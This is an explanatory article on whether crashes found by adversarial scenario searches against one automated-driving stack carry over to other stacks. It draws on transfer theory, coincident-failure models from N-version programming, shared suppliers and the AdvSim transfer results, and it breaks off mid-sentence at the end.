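# How Far Failures Found in One Self-Driving System Apply to Others

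## What does it mean for a driving failure to be general?

Automated driving systems are programs that steer, accelerate and brake a road vehicle using data from its sensors. The complete software, from sensor input to steering and braking commands, is called the stack, and the vehicle it drives is the ego vehicle. Road driving alone cannot establish that a stack is safe. According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A change to the software can also require new evidence. Testers therefore do most of their searching for dangerous failures in simulation, where a crash harms nobody and can be repeated.

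A search for failures finds crashes in one driving system, or in two or three, but the conclusions often extend to others. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested two research models on 500 stretches of recorded traffic, with another car made hostile. They took the drop in scores as showing "the weakness of current end-to-end driving models". Whether that inference is sound depends on how alike driving models are and on what "general" means, since the word is used for at least three different claims.

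### Three ways to build a stack

In a modular stack, separate programs run in sequence, each passing its results to the next. Perception picks out vehicles, people and lane markings from the sensor data, prediction estimates where the vehicles and people will go, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. Apollo, an open-source stack from the Chinese company Baidu, has this design, and *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes its planner. On every cycle, the planner sorts the situation into one of 14 scenes, such as following a lane or turning right at traffic lights. Each scene consists of stages, which for the right turn are stopping at the line, creeping forward and crossing. Each stage runs small tasks, some of which decide how to treat an obstacle while others optimise the path. An engineer can read all this and sometimes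 identify the condition that went wrong. The drawbacks, according to *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026), are that errors accumulate from module to module and that the modules have inconsistent objectives.

An end-to-end model replaces the line of programs with one trained network, which turns sensor input into driving actions or a planned path. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes models that learn by copying expert drivers from models that learn by exploration. The network can still have distinct parts. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) work with two open research models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. In both, a perception part condenses the camera images into an internal summary, and a planning head uses that summary to produce the path.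 But nobody can read a rule about cut-ins from the planning head's weights, so explaining its failures requires experiments.

The newest designs build on vision-language networks, which handle images and text together. Such a model can take commands in everyday language and give reasons for its decisions, and it has some knowledge of the world from outside driving data. But it can also misread what it sees. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) shows a vision-language stack that stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign.

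### How a failure search works

A scenario is a specified traffic situation. *DYNNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) formally defines it by five things: a time limit, the weather, the start and destination of the ego vehicle, the timing of the traffic lights, and the other road users with their paths and speeds. A failure search begins with an ordinary scenario, such as a two-lane road with a slower car ahead in the next lane. The program changes that car's movement, so that it pulls over a little earlier or at a different speed, and runs the stack in the altered scenario. It then checks the run for a collision or some other breach, and keeps the scenarios that made the stack fail. A program looking for collisions can also pick the runs in which the vehicles came closest to each other and alter those again. Kim and colleagues expanded 712 starting scenarios for Apollo into 20,635 test runs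 this way, and 520 of the runs ended in a collision, a vehicle stuck on the road or a failed driving task.

A crash found this way may not be the stack's fault. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier search that produced 1,109 violations in 240 hours, all of which manual diagnosis attributed to the other vehicles. In one of their own examples, a car cuts in at close range while abruptly changing speed, and the ego vehicle brakes but cannot avoid it. Seyam and colleagues filter out such cases by checking whether the ego vehicle could have escaped. They discard a scenario if, after a one-second reaction delay, no drivable path clears the attacking car by four metres. This removed 15 per cent of their attacks. The remaining failures are avoidable in the sense that matters for judging a planner, although the solver that calculates the escape is given the attacker's path in advance.

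The search retains a scenario because one stack failed in it. How any other stack would have behaved plays no part in the choice.

### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 14 metres per second on a real road when a car travelling at 10 metres per second pulls in 12 metres ahead. If neither changes speed, they will collide in three seconds. A human driver brakes in time, and the cameras record it.

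An open-loop test plays a recorded drive to the model and scores the path it plans at each moment, usually by comparing it with what the human driver did. The plan doesn't affect what the model sees next. If the model always brakes half a second too late, the next image still shows the comfortable gap that the human driver's braking preserved, and the score records a series of small errors. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle carries out the plan. The half-second delay then shortens the gap by about two metres, the next image shows the other car closer, and the model has to plan from the worse position its delay created. In the set-up of Geng and colleagues, a traffic simulator moves the vehicles, an image generator draws what the cameras would see, and the model plans a path from those images. The simulator then moves the model's vehicle along that path, and the cycle repeats.

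Open-loop and closed-loop tests can give very different results. Seyam and colleagues retrained DiffusionDrive on scenes made in the style of an open-loop benchmark called Challenger. Its collision rate on that benchmark fell from 1.67 to 0.63 per cent. On NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop test with photorealistic scenes, the rate did not improve: it was 37.5 per cent before the retraining and 38.8 per cent after. A failure found in open loop is thus weak evidence about what the same model would do on the road, let alone what another model would do.

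Closed-loop testing makes it harder to compare stacks on the same scenario. If the other car follows a fixed script, a stack that drives slightly slower may be well behind the point where that car pulls in, and never face the threat. If the other car reacts to the ego vehicle, as in the method of Lu and colleagues, each stack meets a different manoeuvre. "The same scenario" can mean either the same starting conditions and script or the same rules for the other driver, and a study has to state which.

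### One cut-in, three claims

A failure instance is one run in which a given stack fails in a given scenario, while a failure mode is a kind of failure that recurs across scenarios. The 520 Apollo failures are instances. Kim and colleagues sorted them into 156 distinct cases, then into 15 groups by the fault they inferred. One of these groups consists of 20 collisions with a car cutting in. Counting instances therefore gives a much higher total than counting modes, even for the same runs.

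Suppose stack A hits the car that pulled in 12 metres ahead, and stack B is a different product. The narrowest claim of generality is that B also fails in the same scenario. This is simple to test in principle. The tester keeps the road, the starting speeds and the other car's script, replaces A with B, and checks whether B collides more often than it does in the unaltered traffic. Geng and colleagues found that both of their models did much worse against a hostile car, with UniAD falling from 87 per cent of segments completed to 40, and VAD from 81 to 41. These figures show that both models are vulnerable to hostile driving, but not whether a path chosen against UniAD would also have made VAD do worse, because the platform fitted the attack to each model. It first recorded how the model drove and then selected, from 32 candidate paths, the one most dangerous to that model.

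A looser claim is that B has the same failure mode but needs a different trigger. B might brake in time when a car cuts in 12 metres ahead but crash when the gap is eight metres, or crash only if the other car slows down after pulling in. B would then pass the scenarios collected on A, but a new search on B would find cut-in collisions within hours. Seyam and colleagues ran the same search separately against two planners. Cut-ins dominated the attacks on DiffusionDrive, with hardly any head-on threats, while the attacks on SparseDrive were spread over cut-ins, head-on approaches and cars braking in front. So the cut-in weakness appears in both.

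The search kept only the closest attack for each starting scene, so its results are not a full list of DiffusionDrive's weaknesses and do not show that it copes with oncoming cars. On NeuroNCAP, the unmodified DiffusionDrive crashed in 57 per cent of the frontal episodes. Whether two stacks share a failure also depends on how narrowly the failure is defined. "Collides with another vehicle" is so broad that two stacks can share it and have almost nothing in common, whereas "collides with a car that enters at under ten metres and then brakes" may be so narrow that no two stacks ever share it. A claim that two stacks share a failure therefore has content only once somebody has fixed the categories, preferably before looking at the second stack.

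The strongest claim is that the two failures have the same cause. Kim and colleagues describe an Apollo crash into a stopped vehicle. Detection became reliable at about 20 metres and the car needed about 6.5 metres to brake, but the path optimiser prevented full braking. A might hit the car cutting in for the same reason, while B, an end-to-end model, might hit it because its training data contained too few such moments. Seyam and colleagues offer that explanation for their planners, noting that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03 per cent of real driving time. The scenario and failure mode would then be the same for A and B, but the repairs would be unrelated. Conversely, a shared perception defect can cause a cut-in crash in one stack and a missed pedestrian in another.

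Evidence about causes is the hardest to get. Kim and colleagues patched four of their 15 faults and saw the failures disappear, which is good evidence for the causes of those four. The cut-in group was not among them, and the evidence for its cause is manual analysis. Causes are even harder to locate precisely in end-to-end models. Seyam and colleagues found that the model had detected the other vehicle in about 96 per cent of the collisions of both planners. This places the problem in planning in both cases, but it does not show that the two planning heads go wrong in the same way. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) acknowledges that blaming a single component for a closed-loop failure "is not always straightforward", even with the same disturbances applied to the model alone, to its hardware and to a moving car.

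These claims have different uses. A tester who wants to reuse A's crash scenarios on B relies on the narrowest one, that the same scenarios make both systems crash. A regulator deciding whether every manufacturer should investigate cut-ins needs to know only that the systems share a failure mode. An engineer who hopes to apply A's repair to B needs to know that the failures share a cause.

### Why studies test so few stacks

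Many studies test only one driving stack, partly because they set out to compare search methods. One stack is enough for that purpose, as long as every method runs on it. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, acknowledges that results can vary between systems but defends the use of a single stack for this reason. It found that the complete stacks researchers used most often were Apollo and InterFuser, an open end-to-end model. Readers can be misled if they treat a result about a search method as a result about driving.

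Companies keep their stacks closed. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 37 tested a complete stack, and only one of the 37 used a stack whose design was undisclosed. Existing reviews also give limited insight into how companies combine testing techniques, according to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), which draws on practitioners at several companies.

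Computing time matters most for models that drive from camera images, because the simulator has to render every image. Seyam and colleagues needed about 1.4 hours of graphics-processor (GPU) time to render one 5.4-second scene for six cameras. A direct search for 50 scenes would have taken roughly 4,300 GPU hours per planner. They cut the search to about 30 GPU hours by attacking a surrogate, a stand-in that contains the planner's planning head but reads positions on a map instead of images. Each additional planner needs its own surrogate and search.

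Engineering constraints also limit which systems researchers can test. Lu and colleagues ran their main comparison on Apollo 8.0 because the rival tools worked only with that version and because newer versions connect unreliably to simulators. Several older tools depend on LGSVL, a simulator its maker has abandoned. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and Tonella (2026) point out in *PCLA-Bridge* that most published end-to-end models require the sensor layout, coordinates and clock of another simulator, CARLA.

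This last obstacle is shrinking. Drivora puts 12 stacks, covering all three designs, and five search methods behind one interface, though Cheng and colleagues have so far published only demonstrations and leave the systematic comparison for later. PCLA-Bridge runs eight CARLA models in three other simulators without altering them, but it cannot do the same for Autoware, a modular open-source stack. A model that runs in a new simulator may also not drive properly there. SimLingo, a vision-language model, covered 130 metres of its route in one of the new simulators and did not move in a scene in another. If a vehicle never sets off, the fact that it doesn't hit a car cutting in is no evidence that its planner can handle the manoeuvre.

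Some authors acknowledge that testing few systems limits their findings. *EvoEye* (2026) presents a safety monitor evaluated only on Apollo, and says this may limit how far its findings apply to other stacks. Seyam and colleagues list their use of only two planners as their first limitation, and say they would need a third architecture to confirm the trend.

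## Why might a failure stay with one stack, and why might several stacks share it?

A third architecture might fail in the same scenes as DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, or in hardly any of them, and there are good reasons to expect either. A failure may be specific to one stack because a failure search fits its scenarios to one model, and stacks differ in what they detect, how they choose a path and how fast they drive. But several stacks may share a failure because they all drive on the same roads, many are trained on the same recordings, and several carmakers now buy driving software from the same few companies.

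### What ties a failure to one stack

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, write the usual search for failures as an optimisation problem. The search starts from a recorded traffic situation S and looks for the change δ to another car's path that maximises a score J(S, δ; π) while keeping the path valid. The score is high when the ego vehicle comes close to failing, usually with a deduction for unrealistic driving. Here π is the driving policy under test, and changing it generally changes which δ scores highest.

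The search by Seyam and colleagues shows how closely a scene can be tailored to one planner. At each step, the program calculates how a small change in the attacking car's steering and acceleration would alter the outcome, and moves the attacker towards the path that the surrogate's copy of the planning head produces. Another term in the score makes the attacker and the ego vehicle reach the meeting point at the same moment. The head replans as the attacker moves, so the attack accounts for the planner's evasive reaction. Each run takes 40 steps, and each starting scene gets up to 60 runs.

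Every possible cut-in can be plotted as a point, with the gap on one axis and the other car's speed on the other. Each stack crashes in some region of this plot, and the edge of that region is its decision boundary. Suppose stack A crashes whenever a car enters less than 13 metres ahead, and stack B whenever one enters less than nine metres ahead. A search on A that narrows the gap until the first crash will stop at 12.9 metres, which B survives. If the search continues to eight metres, it will find a scenario in which both crash. The same weakness can therefore seem specific to A or shared by both stacks, depending on where the search stopped.

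Stacks also differ in their sensors and in how they interpret images. A camera with 1,600 pixels across a 70-degree view covers about 56 metres at a distance of 40 metres, so an object half a metre wide is about 14 pixels wide in the image. At half the resolution it is seven pixels wide, and a network may miss it. A stack with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance directly, has a second way to detect the object. Even with identical cameras, two image networks can respond to different features of a picture. A failure that begins with a misread image may therefore disappear when the tester switches to a stack with a different camera, added lidar or a different image network.

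A failure can also depend on how a stack produces its path. DiffusionDrive's planning head scores several candidate paths, and the vehicle follows the highest-scoring one. If a path past the attacker scores slightly higher than one that stops behind it, moving the attacker by half a metre may reverse the order. Apollo does not choose among learned candidate paths. Its crash into the stopped vehicle, described above, depended on a path optimiser that prevented full braking, and a stack without that optimiser cannot crash for that reason.

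Some stacks check the learned model's output before the car acts on it. 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), a report on a Japanese industry summit, describes a design proposed by the chipmaker Nvidia. A conventional stack and a reasoning model each generate a path, and an arbitration layer compares the two in real time and selects one. If a hostile cut-in misleads the reasoning model, the arbitration layer can still select the conventional path. A crash found by testing the reasoning model alone might therefore never occur in the car, although the arbitration layer can also make mistakes.

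The last of these mechanisms is that a stack's preferred speed can make the same scripted event easier, whatever the stack's skill. In the cut-in from the previous section, the script might make the other car pull in four seconds after the start. Stack B prefers 13 metres per second to A's 14, so by then it has covered 52 metres instead of 56 and is four metres behind where A was. The gap to the other car is therefore 16 metres instead of 12, and B closes it at three metres per second instead of four. This gives B 5.3 seconds to react instead of three, so it may pass even if it brakes no better than A.

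Where the paths cross, the effect is more abrupt. A car 4.5 metres long, crossing at 10 metres per second, blocks the path of a vehicle 1.8 metres wide for about 0.63 seconds. Suppose the search has timed the crossing so that A arrives halfway through that interval. B needs 4.31 seconds for the same 56 metres, so it arrives when the other car's rear bumper is about to leave its path. At 12.5 metres per second, B would miss the car.

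### How much of an attack carries over between classifiers

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical account of transfer for classifiers, which are simpler than self-driving systems. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as images of handwritten digits into eights and nines. The paper considers an attacker who wants a digit to be misread by a classifier they cannot access. The attacker trains a substitute classifier, called a surrogate, on similar data, finds the small change to the image that does the most damage there, and applies that change to the target.

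Damage here means a rise in the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. For small changes, the rise depends on the gradient, which lists how strongly the loss responds to each pixel. The worst change for the surrogate runs along the surrogate's gradient. If ε is the size of the change, g the length of the target's gradient and φ the angle between the two gradients, the loss of the target rises by approximately

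ε × g × cos φ.

The length g measures how vulnerable the target is to any attack, and the cosine measures how well the surrogate matches the target. An attack developed on the surrogate affects the target as much as a direct attack would when the angle is zero, half as much at 60 degrees, and not at all at 90 degrees.

Whether an attack carries over also depends on how much the surrogate's loss varies with its particular training examples. A complex model can have many local peaks in its loss, and an attack may reach one that exists only in that model. Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with an attack that fails even against the same type of classifier trained on different data. Simpler surrogates tend to have smoother losses, and attacks built on them tend to carry over better.

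The paper tested the theory on digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiment, the target and the surrogate each learned from a separate set of 5,900 images, and the experiment was repeated ten times. There were six kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex form. Where gradients could be calculated, the simpler form had smaller ones. Across the case studies, attacks succeeded more often when the surrogate was better aligned with the target. The paper also repeats an observation from earlier work that attacks carry over better when they push a classifier into a confident error than when they barely fool it. That fits the map of cut-ins, where both stacks failed at the eight-metre gap and only one failed at the 12.9-metre gap.

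The formula covers one decision about one input. A driving stack makes many decisions in a scenario, and each one changes what it sees next, so the angle between two gradients can't be used to calculate a crash rate. The idea of alignment is still useful for traffic. Shortening the gap of a cut-in makes the scenario harder for almost any stack, whereas shifting a car sideways to change which of two candidate paths a stack chooses may make it harder for only that stack.

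### Programs written apart that failed together

Software engineers studied shared failures long before there were driving models to test. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, because the probability that two fail on the same input is then the product of two small probabilities. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

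Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote programs from the same specification, to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the task with each other, but could consult any reference book. Each student received 15 sample inputs for debugging. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a common test would not filter out common faults. The resulting 27 programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from California, all ran on the same million random inputs. A 28th program, already tested on several million cases, supplied the correct answers.

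Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

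Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed on every one of those inputs. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Contact between students at one university does not explain this overlap, because the two programs came from different universities. Program 20 failed 936 times, so program 8 failed on only about a third of those inputs. A tester who started with program 8 would therefore have concluded that all failures carry over, while one who started with program 20 would have concluded that most do not.

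Some of the coincidences came from the same mistake in reasoning. Three points on a straight line form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. In the terms of the previous section, these four programs shared a cause but almost no failing scenarios.

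The programs were short, between 327 and 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson write that they do not know whether the result extends to other programs. But *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that later experiments gave similar results. It also points out a less often quoted part of the finding, that a majority vote among three of the 27 programs was on average about ten times as reliable as a single program. Separate development prevented many shared failures, though it did not make the programs fail independently.

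### Why hard situations are enough

Programs can fail together even if their developers have never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, using a model built on one quantity that works equally well for driving. That quantity, θ(x), is the share of stacks that fail in scenario x, out of all the stacks that development teams might produce, including those that nobody has built.

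Fix one scenario x and pick two stacks at random, independently of each other. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Now let the scenario vary as it does in traffic. A single stack fails with the average probability E[θ], and two stacks both fail with the average of the squares, E[θ²]. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging that definition gives

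P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Independence would give (E[θ])² alone. Because a variance is never negative, two randomly chosen stacks fail together at least as often as that, and the two figures agree only if every scenario is equally hard. Dividing by E[θ] gives the probability that a second stack fails in a scenario that has defeated the first:

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

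Suppose that half of all stacks fail in each of 10 scenarios out of 1,000, and that none fail in the other 990. A stack then fails in 0.5 per cent of scenarios on average. Two stacks both fail in 0.25 per cent, because the ten hard scenarios are one per cent of the total and a quarter of all pairs fail in each. If one stack fails in a scenario, the second therefore has a 50 per cent chance of failing too, a hundred times its average rate. If 0.5 per cent of stacks failed in every scenario instead, the average failure rate would be the same, but the second stack's chance of failing would stay at 0.5 per cent after the first had failed. Average failure rates therefore can't show how often stacks fail in the same scenarios.

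The stacks in the example do not influence each other. One stack's failure is simply evidence that the scenario is hard. This matters for any car that carries two planners as a safeguard. In one case that Eckhardt and Lee calculate, a vote among five versions cuts the failure probability by about two orders of magnitude, whereas it would fall by more than five orders of magnitude if the versions failed independently.

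A failure search can turn up scenarios that no driver could survive. Adding ten of these to the example raises the probability that a second stack fails when the first does from 0.5 to 0.83, although the stacks have gained no weakness that anyone could repair. Overlap between stacks is informative only after the tester removes these unavoidable cases.

The model can also overestimate how many failures stacks share, because it assumes that scenarios arrive at random. A search selects scenarios that make one stack fail, and it can find some that are hard for no other stack. If 20 of 100 reported crashes occur in scenarios where half of all stacks fail, and the other 80 exploit a peculiarity of the source stack, a second stack will fail in about 10 of the 100. A crash in ordinary traffic is therefore better evidence of a shared difficulty than a crash found by a search that had thousands of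 attempts.

The formula also describes the average over many pairs of stacks. As Eckhardt and Lee note, two particular stacks may share no failing scenario, even if most pairs do.

### Designs made different on purpose

If common difficulty makes failures coincide, a developer might look for designs that find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Write θA(x) for the share of stacks of design A that fail in scenario x, and θB(x) for the corresponding share of design B. In a fixed scenario, one stack of each design both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over scenarios gives

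P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance at the end is positive if scenarios that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. So stacks of different designs can, in principle, fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose stack A uses only cameras and stack B has lidar. Each design has ten hard scenarios in every 1,000, and half of the stacks of that design fail in each one. If stacks fail only in their design's hard scenarios, each stack fails in 0.5 per cent of all scenarios, however many hard scenarios the two designs share. If they share all ten, B's probability of failing in a scenario where A failed is 0.5. If they share five, it is 0.25, and if they share none, it is zero.

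It is doubtful whether negative covariance occurs in real projects. The Knight and Leveson data gave a positive correlation. Data from another experiment, with planted errors, gave a negative one, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They expect positive correlation in practice, with a smaller overlap than between two programs of the same design. They also warn that a much less reliable second design can add more joint failures than its difference from the first removes.

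For driving, whether a failure stays with one stack or is shared by several must depend on what makes the scenario hard. Lidar changes which objects are hard to detect, but it does not make it easier to predict whether the driver in the next lane will give way. In the collisions that Seyam and colleagues analysed, the planners had nearly always detected the other vehicle, so a better sensor would probably have prevented few of them.

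### Common data, common tests and common suppliers

Learned planners can also share failures because they learn by copying examples. Two planners trained on the same recordings have no examples of the situations those recordings leave out, even if their networks have nothing in common. Seyam and colleagues rely heavily on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. It supplied the starting scenes for the attacks, the training data for both surrogates and the only training data for the image generator. Their two planners have different architectures, but comparing them cannot show how a planner trained on other roads would behave.

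Stacks tested on the same scenarios can end up with the same failures. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that debugging makes individual versions more reliable but may also make them less diverse. If every developer fixes the faults that one set of scenarios reveals, the remaining faults will tend to be those the set misses. Shared components add to this, because models that use the same image network can inherit the same misreadings. Experimenters have measured this effect with deliberately misleading images.

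The car industry is adding common suppliers on a large scale. Potter's *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* lists Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars, Volkswagen Commercial Vehicles, Lucid, the ride-hailing company Bolt and the truck company Einride as users of Hyperion, Nvidia's set of computers and sensors. Companies can combine Hyperion with Nvidia's driving software, Alpamayo, or with their own. Mercedes-Benz and Volvo are adopting Alpamayo, and Bolt plans to use it in at least 25,000 Lucid vehicles across Europe. Einride keeps its own driving software but uses Alpamayo to help train and validate it. As of October 2026, none of these projects was a full commercial service.

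Alpamayo is a foundation model, a large general network that others adapt to their own products. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, the version that Nvidia announced in August 2026 has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. That is too large for a car, so Nvidia shrinks it to about two billion, partly by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The small model can copy the large one's errors along with its skills. It is unclear how many of those errors survive the shrinking and each carmaker's own adjustments. Nvidia also plans to give away its simulator and training environment, and Potter describes a safety programme, with Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Jaguar Land Rover among its members, that uses shared scenarios and performance targets. Carmakers could then share both the driving model and the tests used to check it.

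Wayve, a British company, sells an end-to-end model to several manufacturers. Stellantis plans to build it into its own driver-assistance platform. Nissan is using it for the next generation of its ProPILOT system, and GreenFleet's *Nissan to introduce AI driver assistance tech from Wayve* describes a September 2025 prototype that combined it with Nissan's own perception technology and lidar. Volkswagen may also use it. IT之家's *消息称Wayve将为大众供应自动驾驶解决方案* (2026) relays a German newspaper report that Wayve has beaten more than ten competitors to supply the company, and that Volkswagen's software subsidiary, CARIAD, would fit the model to hardware developed with Bosch. In March 2026, Qualcomm (2026) announced a pre-integrated system with Wayve's software for any carmaker. An announcement from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan describes Wayve's product as a single platform for different vehicles, brands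 and markets.

Cars that share software can still fail differently. Nissan's lidar could prevent a perception failure that a camera-only car running the same model would suffer, while a planning failure would be more likely to appear in both. Cars can also run different releases, and each manufacturer may set its own preferred speed, which is enough to prevent a failure that depends on precise timing. Recall records are one place to look for defects that spread through shared software.

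A small extension of the Eckhardt and Lee formula shows when common suppliers matter most. Suppose that a fraction s of all pairs of cars runs the same software and always behaves identically. Those pairs fail together whenever one of them fails, so

P(both fail) = s × E[θ] + (1 − s) × E[θ²].

Let s be 0.2. In the example with ten hard scenarios, the probability that a second car fails after the first rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With the same failures spread evenly over all scenarios, it rises from 0.005 to about 0.2. A common supplier thus adds little overlap in scenarios where many stacks already fail, but far more among failures that would otherwise have stayed with one product.

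This also makes a car's brand a poor guide to which cars are likely to fail alike. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz signed an agreement to put Wayve's model into production cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). In October, it expanded its partnership with Nvidia (Vimal, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz expands automated driving alliance with Nvidia*). A future Mercedes might therefore share more driving software with a Nissan than with another Mercedes.

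## How can one measure whether a failure carries over?

A common supplier is a reason to expect two stacks to share failures, but finding out whether they do requires running one on the scenarios where the other failed. Suppose stack B crashes in 22 per cent of the scenarios that a search generated to make stack A crash. That figure means little by itself, because B may crash nearly as often in ordinary traffic, or far more often in scenarios generated to make B crash. B's crashes may also occur mainly in scenarios where A did not crash, or where nobody could have avoided a crash.

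In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021) built a set of scenes to make each of four driving systems fail, then ran all four systems on every set. The systems are too old for the results to show how current planners behave, but the same calculation works for newer ones.

### Four systems on each other's worst scenes

The team started with 5,000 recordings of driving in North American cities, each 25 seconds long. In each, it looked for the six seconds when the car's possible paths most often conflicted with the movements of other road users. This left 409 scenes for testing and 3,953 for training.

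In each test scene, a program altered the path of one other vehicle, normally the nearest. It could move the vehicle's starting position by up to five metres, change its starting speed by up to five metres per second, and vary its steering and acceleration afterwards. The program started with 200,000 random paths and discarded those that left the road, hit another road user or would have hit the human driver's car on its recorded path. It then had 75 attempts to find the path that did the most damage, using the results so far to choose which path to try next.

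Moving a vehicle changes how it reflects the laser beams and what it hides behind it. The program therefore deleted the vehicle from the recorded lidar data, filled the hole with background, inserted simulated points at the new position and removed whatever the vehicle would now hide, so a failure could begin in perception as well as in planning.

Wang and colleagues tested four designs. Imitation learning (IL) predicts the ego vehicle's future positions directly from lidar data and a map. NMP learns a cost for every place the vehicle could go and picks a low-cost path. PLT is modular, and its planner weighs a set of safety costs that people can interpret. P3 predicts which areas other road users will occupy and plans around them.

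The test was open loop. Each system received one second of lidar data and returned a plan for the next five seconds, which it could not revise. The program then moved every vehicle along its path and checked whether the ego vehicle hit anything. The fixed plans and unusually busy scenes help to explain why all four systems crashed so often even in unaltered traffic. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a collision within five seconds, with a column for each system tested and a row for each set of scenes.

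| Scenes built against | IL | NMP | PLT | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system (unaltered) | 20.4 | 14.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 |
| IL | 25.2 | 17.1 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| NMP | 24.9 | 42.2 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| PLT | 21.2 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 13.1 |
| P3 | 26.4 | 24.2 | 22.2 | 32.0 |

Scenes built against one system raised that system's collision rate by an average of 19 percentage points and other systems' rates by an average of four. Roughly a fifth of the increase therefore carried over, though the amount varied widely between pairs of systems.

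### The transfer ratio

To compare pairs, call the system that the search attacked the source and the system that then drives in the scenes the target. Write b for the target's collision rate in unaltered scenes, c(s→t) for its rate in the source's scenes, and c(t→t) for its rate in scenes built against the target itself. The transfer ratio is

(c(s→t) − b) / (c(t→t) − b).

A ratio of zero means the source's scenes were no more dangerous to the target than ordinary traffic, and a ratio of one means they were as dangerous as scenes built to endanger the target.

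NMP's scenes raised P3's rate from 8.5 to 14.0 per cent, a rise of 5.5 points, while P3's own scenes raised it by 23.5 points. The ratio is 5.5 / 23.5, or 0.23. From P3 to PLT it is 10.1 / 19.5, or 0.52, the highest value for any target other than IL. PLT and P3 use the same type of perception network, but that does not by itself explain the high value, because the ratio from PLT to P3 is only 0.20. Wang and colleagues point instead to P3's robustness. P3 crashed least in ordinary scenes, so a scene that makes it crash is probably hard for other systems too, like the cut-in at eight metres in the earlier example.

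The ratio from IL to P3 is −0.07 because P3 crashed less often in IL's scenes than in the unaltered ones. One possible reason is that the team had picked the original scenes for their close encounters, and moving the nearest vehicle can break up an encounter. The altered vehicle also had to stay clear of the human driver's path. After five seconds in the unaltered scenes, P3's plans were on average 4.7 metres from that path and IL's were 8.7 metres away, so a vehicle placed where IL tends to stray may be out of P3's way.

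The ratio is misleading when IL is the target. IL's own scenes raised its collision rate by only 4.8 points, and dividing by such a small number makes even a small rise look like complete transfer. NMP's scenes raised IL's collision rate by 4.5 points, less than they raised P3's, yet the ratio from NMP to IL is 0.94, four times the ratio from NMP to P3. The ratio from P3 to IL is 1.25.

The search was part of the problem because its score rewarded plans that strayed from the human driver's path as well as plans that ended in a collision. Against IL, it mostly produced plans that strayed, and the average distance from the human path grew from 8.7 to 10.8 metres. In P3's scenes, IL stayed closer to the human path, at 8.4 metres, but crashed slightly more often. The denominator therefore depends on how good the search was as well as on how fragile the target is, and a ratio above one is mainly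 a sign that the search against the target was too weak. Anyone who publishes transfer ratios should also report the rises in percentage points.

### How firm are the percentages?

Each percentage is based on at most 409 scenes, because the program skipped any scene in which no vehicle had at least 100 permissible paths. One percentage point is therefore about four scenes, and IL's entire rise in its own scenes represents about 20 of them.

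The standard error of a rate p measured on n scenes is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For a rate of 25 per cent and 409 scenes, it is 2.1 percentage points, so the 95 per cent range is about four points either way. The range for a difference between two rates is wider. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, IL's rise is 4.8 points, give or take 5.7, so the true rise could be zero. The unaltered and altered scenes come from the same recordings, so comparing them scene by scene would probably narrow the range, but that requires the results for each scene.

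The same calculation gives these approximate ranges for the ratios:

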